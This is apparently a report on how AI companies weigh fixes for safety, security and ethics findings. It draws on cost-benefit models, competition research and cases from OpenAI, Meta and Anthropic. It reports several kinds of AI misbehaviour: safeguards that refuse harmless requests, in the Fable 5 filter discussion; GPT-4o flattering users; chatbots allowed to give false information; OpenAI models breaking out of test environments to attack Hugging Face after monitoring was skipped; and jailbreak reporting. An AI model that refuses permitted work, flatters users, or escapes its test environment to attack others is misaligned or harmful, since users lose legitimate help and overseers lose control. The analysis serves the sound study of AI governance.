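The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), by Axios, reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the index's risk assessment section, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a C+ for each of the top three companies, a D+ for Meta and a D- for SpaceXAI.

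These grades are only a rough guide to how companies treat reports, because they also cover governance, research and published safety plans. The sources also disagree about Meta. The Future of Life Institute credits it with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave list it among the developers that exclude jailbreaks.

### Security warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's poor record on security reports suggests that companies don't simply care about security and not about behaviour. The New York Times described that record in September 2026, in a story that also ran as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that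 the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others.

The Times had seen the messages, so the exchange is well supported. It is less clear that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The warning also concerned what the models might do, so it was a safety finding as much as a security one.

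The complaints from outside researchers are easier to classify. They told the Times that they had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and other flaws that exposed computer code and users' chats, and that the company at first disregarded them. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese account of the same story, describes two cases:

- In July the security firm Hacktron reported a flaw that would have opened all of OpenAI's internal conversations on Slack, its messaging system. OpenAI first objected to how Hacktron had tested it. The company's head of information security later apologised, and OpenAI paid $6,500.
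- In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported that an attacker who had already broken into a device could get a user's full ChatGPT history. The report sat in the bounty programme until Patrick Wardle of the foundation contacted people he knew at OpenAI. Engineers then fixed the flaw, and the company paid $500.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every security report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. Both flaws seem to have eventually led to action, so they are evidence of poor triage more than of a refusal to fix things.

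Other warnings went unheeded for much longer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. One concern was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many unrelated projects. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories.

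### Security against ethics, or cheap against costly

Security flaws are usually cheaper to fix than problems with a model's behaviour, so the published rules can't show whether companies respond to the type of finding or to the cost of the fix. Unusual cases, where a security flaw is expensive to fix or a behaviour problem is cheap to fix, are useful for telling these apart.

OpenAI seems slower to fix security problems when the fix would hold up its work. It put off restricting access to code, which slows down everyone who uses it, and monitoring more closely, which can delay a release. But it readily corrected a flaw in its coding tool Codex that let attackers run their own code on a user's machine, as Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) records.

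Government testers have reported both security flaws and jailbreaks to OpenAI and seen fixes. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of a report from the US government's AI testing centre. It also said the UK's AI Security Institute had sent more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. This is the company's own account of partners it had invited to test its products, and it probably chose its best examples. But it suggests that a developer can act on jailbreaks when it wants to.

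The effort a report requires doesn't fully explain whether a company responds. xAI didn't answer Barton-Cooper's email, though a reply would have taken almost no effort, and Hacktron and Objective-See had trouble reporting flaws that were apparently easy to fix. Personal contacts seem to matter a good deal. Wardle needed them to get a security flaw to the right engineers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed them for jailbreaks.

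Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure matters most, and their main example is Anthropic. In 2026 the US government asked the company to restrict access to its model Fable 5 because of concerns about cyberattacks. Anthropic then set up a channel where anyone can report jailbreaks of the model that enable cyberattacks, and publish them after agreeing on the timing. For jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, it still accepts reports only from selected researchers and imposes much stricter secrecy. Secrecy about the details may be justified, since a patch can't undo the publication of a weapon recipe, but that doesn't explain why so few people can submit reports.

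OpenAI also became willing to pay for expensive measures after the attack on Hugging Face. In August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. 杨 reports that in September the company paused training of its most powerful models and postponed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from its own researchers. In November it raised its top security bounty to nearly $172,000, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. Postponing a major model probably cost far more than the extra monitoring the two employees had wanted, but by then the company was under worldwide scrutiny and doing nothing had also become expensive.

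## When fixing a problem pays for the company

OpenAI's change of course after the attack on Hugging Face is what one would expect of a company that compares the cost of a fix with the cost of leaving a problem alone. In the simplest version of that comparison, a company that cares only about profit fixes a problem when

C + R < p × L

- C is the cost of the fix.
- R is the revenue the company gives up by making it.
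- p is the chance that the problem becomes public and people trace it to the company.
- L is what the company loses if they do, through departing customers, fines and damages.

p × L is the expected loss that falls on the company itself. Strictly, R should be lost profit, and L should include only losses the fix would prevent, but the rough version is good enough here.

The table applies the rule to the three findings, with invented figures for one year. (The C in the formula is a cost and has nothing to do with finding C.)

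| Finding | C | R | p | L | C + R | p × L | Fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaked chats | $0.5m | 0 | 0.8 | $50m | $0.5m | $40m | Yes |
| B: flattery | $2m | $100m | 0.1 | $300m | $102m | $30m | No |
| C: worse answers in a dialect | $5m | 0 | 0.02 | $20m | $5m | $0.4m | No |

The company fixes A because the expected loss is 80 times the cost of the fix. It leaves B alone because flattery earns it money. It also leaves C alone, even though the fix wouldn't reduce revenue, because it expects to lose only $400,000 by ignoring the problem. So a company can neglect a problem that earns it nothing.

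Several changes would make the company fix B:

| Change to finding B | C + R | p × L | Fix? | What could cause the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | $102m | $120m | Yes | Reporting channels, audits, disclosure laws, whistleblower protection |
| L rises from $300m to $1.1bn | $102m | $110m | Yes | Liability, fines, customers who leave |
| R falls from $100m to $20m | $22m | $30m | Yes | A rule that makes rivals change their models too |
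| C falls from $2m to 0 | $100m | $30m | No | Subsidies, shared research and tools |

R is lower in the third row because users who miss the flattery can no longer get it from a competitor. Free engineering help wouldn't change the decision on B, but it could change the decision on C. If outside researchers gave the company a tested remedy for C that cost $300,000 to install, installing it would pay. Without that help, fixing C would pay only if p rose from 2% to more than 25%, or L from $20 million to more than $250 million.

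### Meta's sums on scam ads

Outsiders rarely see calculations like these, but Meta's internal documents on scam advertising reached Reuters. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the resulting articles. They mostly concern ads on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models, but the choice was similar. Meta could check every advertiser's identity, which its staff expected to reduce fraud, or carry on as before.

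Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion (C). Staff noted that blocking unverified advertisers could also cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion (R). Together these costs come to as much as $9.9 billion, while the company expected fines for scam ads of up to $1 billion. It decided not to verify every advertiser unless lawmakers required it. These figures come from separate documents, and fines are only part of L, but the other parts would have to be very large to close the gap.

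In Taiwan, by contrast, fixing the problem cost Meta less than leaving it alone. Regulators said they would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers. Meta also lost less revenue than it first appeared, because its systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries and recouped much of the money. The harm moved abroad with the ads, so a national rule may do less good overall than it does in the country that adopts it.

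Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed this account. He said that the documents gave "a selective view", that the company has no policy of acting only when forced, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. He also said that verification works best alongside other tools. Still, the documents are good evidence that Meta staff weighed user protection against revenue in roughly these terms.

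In an AI example from the same articles, Meta changed its chatbot rules after p rose sharply. The written rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages in August 2025, after Reuters asked about them, but kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic roleplay with adults.

### Why the expected loss is often small

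L includes only the company's own losses, which can be much smaller than the harm. Suppose the worse answers in finding C cost three million speakers of the dialect $10 each per year in wasted time and bad advice. The total is $30 million, so a $5 million fix would be well worth it for society. But few people would sue over $10, and the company's expected loss of $400,000 is only about 1% of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

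Whether fixing a problem pays also depends on whom the problem harms. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when UK regulators announced fines. Reputational damage averaged almost nine times the fine, but only misconduct that hurt people who dealt with the firm, such as customers and investors, caused it. When the victims were third parties, the share price rose slightly if it moved at all. In a VoxEU column, the same researchers concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

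If AI companies' shares behaved the same way, a company fined $10 million for leaking customers' chats would lose roughly $100 million in total, while one fined the same amount for a jailbreak that helped someone attack a stranger would lose about $10 million. The study covers financial firms, and a chatbot scandal might upset customers more than a banking offence would. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that bad publicity can replace fines when the victims aren't customers.

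The loss counts for even less if it comes later. If the $300 million loss from finding B came ten years from now, a company that discounts the future at 10% a year would count it as about $116 million today. The managers who made the decision may also have left by then.

p depends partly on how easily someone can prove the problem. Finding C's p of 0.02 could come from a 20% chance that anyone notices the pattern and a 10% chance that they can then convincingly blame the model. With finding B, the company can dispute whether the behaviour is wrong at all, since many adults like a friendly assistant and there is no agreed measure of how much agreement is too much. Finding A is harder to dispute, and unlike B and C, it involves a flaw that attackers are looking for, which raises p every day the flaw stays open.

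For the very worst outcomes, L has an upper limit. A company with $100 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $1 trillion in damage. Insurance could in principle cover more, but *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### What competitors do to R

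A fix costs more revenue when customers can easily switch to a competitor. Delaying a release for more tests, for example, gives less careful rivals time to take market share. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) relied on general economic theory and evidence from other industries because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Economists have since built several models of such investment.

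Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI developers during a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The developers go too fast because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize and counts only its own share of the catastrophe risk that its speed creates. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%.

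In the model, requiring developers to spend more on safety reduces the risk much less than a common limit on speed. If each developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 53.6%, because they would still be racing. One developer slowing down alone also achieves much less, since its rivals slow down only partly. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

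Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and readers shouldn't rely on them much. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of the problem that Gan attributes to competition also depends partly on the method. The model assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then makes the contest for the prize strong enough to explain that choice. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing the two forces, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. The more robust conclusion is that a common rule removes a cost that a company would bear if it acted alone, as in the third row of the table for finding B.

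Rival firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If their AI gets ahead of that knowledge, they risk a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone), but holding back is. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

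This kind of restraint works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a cheater can build up a lead before its rival responds. AI companies already keep some of their strongest models private. The mechanism also gives firms no reason to act on findings B and C, since neither flattery nor bad answers in a dialect will put the whole industry out of business.

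Experiments with people are consistent with the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave similarly, the ones trailing the leaders would be the least likely to accept a costly fix. However, companies also have to consider customers and legal risks, which the participants did not.

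### Does safety already sell?

Arguably, the market already rewards some fixes. Business customers in particular have reputations to protect, and a chatbot that gives their clients false legal advice can embarrass them. A safer model is a better product for these customers, so a fix can bring in revenue, which makes R negative.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a supply chain in which one company provides a model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. They generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition encourages safety in this model but discourages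 it in Gan's, because accidents cost Tsoy's firms money directly, while much of the risk in Gan's model falls on others.

The provider may still spend too little. Suppose it could spend $6 million on safety training that would save its customers $10 million. If it can recover only half of that saving in higher fees, it loses $1 million on the training. The customers would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates alone. Higher fines for accidents, compulsory minimum standards and subsidies all raise safety spending in the model, though very strict standards could drive the provider out of the market.

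Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the paper's main measure of welfare doesn't count harm to consumers from accidents. So firms that spend more than is best for the industry may still spend less than is best for the public. The model also assumes that accidents cost firms money, but a problem like finding C, which hardly anyone notices, might never cost them anything.

Consumers will pay for safety too, at least when somebody guarantees it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants in an experiment could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and people who chose to use the personalised AI service tended to bid more than that. However, the label was perfectly reliable, which few real labels are. It also protected the buyer against something like finding A. Users seem much less likely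 to pay extra for a guarantee that the chatbot will flatter them less, or that it won't help strangers make a weapon.

Anthropic's customers seem to want protection for themselves more than for others. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they disliked having to let Anthropic store their data for safety monitoring, and the company developed a way to monitor use without storing it. They also complained that its models refused requests too often, and the company relaxed some of its safeguards.

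### Needless refusals

Those customers had a point, because a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones. When dangerous requests are rare, it can easily block more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches all of those but also stops 1% of ordinary questions. It would stop about 100 ordinary questions for every dangerous one. Students and doctors would bear most of the inconvenience.

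Something similar happened with Fable 5. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it called the guardrails "still stricter than would be ideal", according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. One security researcher said the model refused to read a blog post, and another said that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. In July Anthropic added a stronger filter, which it acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* would flag harmless coding requests more often. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of times the system switched to a weaker model by about 85% in tests. The following month, Axios reported that some users would see about 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity.

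The percentages don't show whether Anthropic gave up safety for sales, because more accurate filters could have kept most of the protection while annoying fewer people. But customers notice a needless refusal at once and complain, while a dangerous answer may do its damage months later, if ever, and to somebody else. A company that listens mainly to its customers will therefore tend to loosen a filter too much.

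Some findings are also wrong, and fixing a problem that doesn't exist wastes C + R. If a finding has only a 50% chance of being right, the expected benefit of acting on it may be half as large. That gives a company a legitimate reason to check finding C more carefully than finding A before paying for a fix. But a false accusation can also hurt the business, so a company may still profit from changing a product that had nothing wrong with it.

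### When companies don't follow the sum

Managers sometimes turn down money because they think something is wrong. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in a filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal may have helped the company keep staff who would have objected to such uses, and L should include the cost of losing them. Still, the decision is hard to explain by profit alone.

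Anthropic's legal form also gives its managers some room to act this way. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this.

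One could add a term M to the right-hand side for the profit that managers will give up to do what they think is right. Anthropic's M seems to have been large enough to cover lost government business, but not the cost of falling behind its rivals. In February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell short. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Kaplan's argument has some merit, because in Gan's model, too, a lone developer that slows down reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. But it also means that M can't be relied on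 where R is largest.

Companies also fail to make fixes that would clearly pay. OpenAI's first response to Hacktron's report about its Slack messages is one example, since the fix was apparently cheap and the possible loss enormous. The inequality can't explain such failures because it assumes a single decision-maker who knows all four numbers, and the person who first reads a report at a large company may not know any of them.

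## How safety and ethics findings are decided on inside companies

A decision about a safety or ethics finding usually involves several groups. Safety testers, fairness researchers, or the people who shape a chatbot's manner are responsible for the finding, while another group is responsible for the product and its launch date. When they disagree, executives decide. The result depends a good deal on which figures the company uses to judge each group, and on who can stop a launch without anyone else's agreement.

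The testers who notice finding B, the flattering chatbot, usually can't retrain the model themselves. The product manager wants to launch on time and is responsible for how many people use the chatbot. If they take their disagreement to an executive, the testers have no comparable data to set against the manager's chart of rising use. Finding C, the worse answers in a minority dialect, may be even less likely to lead to a change, because the researchers who discover it may have no part in launches. Finding A, the leaked chats, goes to a security team, whose approval many software companies require before a release.

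### Rewards for what managers can count

OpenAI didn't always care how many people used its products. In early 2023 it contracted an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

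Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how rewarding work that is easy to measure can crowd out other work. Suppose a team is responsible for both raising engagement, which the company can measure every day, and preventing harm, which it can't measure well. If the company rewards engagement more strongly, the team spends more effort on it. Because time and attention are limited, the team then does less to prevent harm, even if nobody wanted that.

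A simplified version of their model uses these quantities:

- e is the team's effort on engagement, and h is its effort on preventing harm.
- a is the reward for each unit of e, such as a bonus or a better chance of promotion.
- m is the satisfaction the team gets from each unit of h, since people take some care without being paid for it.
- k, between 0 and 1, is how much work on one task makes work on the other more tiring.

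The team chooses e and h to maximise

ae + mh − ½(e² + h²) − keh.

As long as it does some of both, the solution is

e = (a − km)/(1 − k²) and h = (m − ka)/(1 − k²).

Raising *a* therefore lowers *h*, even though the team cares about harm as much as before. In the example below, *m* is 3 and *k* is 0.5. A unit of harm prevention in this example is worth three times as much to the company as a unit of engagement work.

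| Reward for engagement (a) | Effort on engagement (e) | Effort on preventing harm (h) | Value to the company (e + 3h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

When the company doubles the reward, it ends up worse off by its own standard, even though a manager who looks only at engagement would see engagement triple.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity. Workers on a flat wage produced a lot more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers already paid by the piece produced only slightly more, with no loss of quality. Software teams are very different from factory workers, and some AI researchers chose their jobs because they worry about harm, so their m may be high.

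The harm itself can also raise engagement, as when flattery brings some users back, and this makes the problem worse than in the model. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use hurt them, because lonely or distressed people may use it more. But given this result, a manager can't treat a rise in use as evidence that users are doing well.

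Holmström and Milgrom suggested two remedies. A company can weaken the reward for the measured task, and they found that a fixed salary can be best even when a good measure exists. It can also assign hard-to-measure tasks to other people. AI companies have done this by setting up safety teams, which protects the time spent on safety. But someone must still choose between a safety team's advice and a product team's figures, and the figures look like stronger evidence.

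### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but the company thought that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

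OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally gave good results. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Staff used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. No launch test measured flattery, though Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, trying the update on a small number of real users. These users liked the update, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they were more likely to return daily.

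OpenAI wrote that some of the people who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning, and a missing test explains less of the failure than the company implied. In both accounts, OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the user data and went ahead, which it later called "the wrong call".

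The update reached all users between 24 and 25 April, and complaints began at once. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could easily restore an earlier version, and public ridicule had put pressure on it to withdraw the new one. But it went back only to the version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

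OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised changes to training. The longer account a few days later changed the launch rules. OpenAI said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
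- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The first rule most directly addresses what went wrong in April, because a tester's judgement can now stop a launch without quantitative evidence. It sets no threshold for how much doubt is enough, so executives still have a lot of discretion. The tests for sycophancy may matter as much because, in Holmström and Milgrom's terms, they turn part of an unmeasured task into a measured one.

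OpenAI did later accept some user dissatisfaction. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

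The old measure also kept its influence. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By the time of the message, the company estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable for most users, but the return rate can't distinguish them from users in trouble.

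### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Meta limited how much revenue staff could give up to protect users. "We have specific revenue guardrails," a manager wrote. The limit appears in internal documents on scam advertising that Reuters described in November 2025. They date from 2021 to 2025 and come from the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. According to a document from February 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included revenue from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

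Meta had estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. If that share was right and held steady, the limit would have let the team cut revenue from these ads by about 1.5%. Another document put revenue from just the scam ads with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and the limit was about 4% of that.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but declined to give it. He also said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

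Meta's targets partly support Stone's reply. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. Meta could hardly have planned such a reduction if it strictly refused to lose more than 0.15% of revenue, unless it expected legitimate advertisers to replace most of the money. The limit applied to one team, and other teams may have had more freedom. Still, the manager who wrote "Let's be cautious" evidently expected that team to take the limit seriously.

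The later Reuters articles collected by the Pulitzer Prizes describe how Meta's staff dealt with such limits. In May 2025 staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads from China in a month. Most of the spending was by partners with special protections. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the partners who controlled the accounts, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on advertising growth wouldn't object. Meta's spokesman said these figures weren't final and that the company had removed many dozens of accounts.

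A special team had earlier shown that stricter enforcement was possible by cutting prohibited ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China in the second half of 2024. According to a document, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 prohibited ads were back to about 16% of revenue from China. Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The people responsible for the finding could not keep their team running, whoever made the decision to close it.

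### What ethics staff have said about their work

Well before these cases, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people in similar positions for *Owning Ethics*. They studied "ethics owners", the staff in Silicon Valley companies whose job is to deal with ethical problems. These people had to fit their work to the prevailing beliefs that talented engineers can judge ethics for themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market limits what a company can do. An ethics owner could get agreement on a checklist much more easily than on abandoning a profitable product.

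Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. They described responsible AI work that was often voluntary, that managers didn't reward, and that companies took up mainly after outside pressure such as bad press. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who did ethics work in technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and to quantify their concerns when goals depended on metrics. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem was a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

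For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, not only ethics specialists, and interviewed 21. Many could identify an ethical problem but couldn't get it fixed, so training them to spot problems would have done little to help. Worries about money or immigration status made some reluctant to push for a fix.

The studies are small, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to take part, so the studies can't show how often companies reject findings. They are more convincing about how companies come to reject them, because different researchers heard very similar accounts. The April 2025 case also closely fits the complaints about launches and metrics.

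In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru had set conditions for complying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived a day before its deadline, too late for proper review, and ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. The dispute was more about publishing a finding than fixing a product, but Google ran the review process and also made the kind of product that the paper criticised.

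Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had trouble finding anyone who would take responsibility for a safety problem he reported. In late 2023 he discovered that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and told the company. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model. He said OpenAI didn't reply and Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete a public letter about the problem. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. Microsoft said it had strong internal channels for such concerns, and OpenAI said his method didn't get past its safeguards. After CNBC, a news channel, published his account, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts behind the pictures.

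More recent evidence comes largely from journalists. OpenAI has continued to reorganise. It disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members elsewhere, according to Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company also broke up its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this, and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports that it had made only one change of leadership.

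In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he was given concerned how he had communicated with METR, the outside group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Colleagues may become more cautious either way, as the three researchers feared, if they can't tell where the company draws the line. (A later section covers legal protection for staff.)

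### When companies accepted a cost

Companies do sometimes act on findings that are expensive or hard to address, and one case closely resembles finding C. Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that its own tests before release hadn't covered enough varieties of speech, and that it had since brought in a sociolinguist and begun collecting more varied recordings. This is the company's own account, and it followed an outside study that named Microsoft alongside its competitors. A gap in word errors is also easier to measure than a difference in the quality of advice.

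OpenAI made much larger sacrifices after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Separately, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones. News reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run in August 2026 after an internal risk rating were roughly right, but they merged these two measures.

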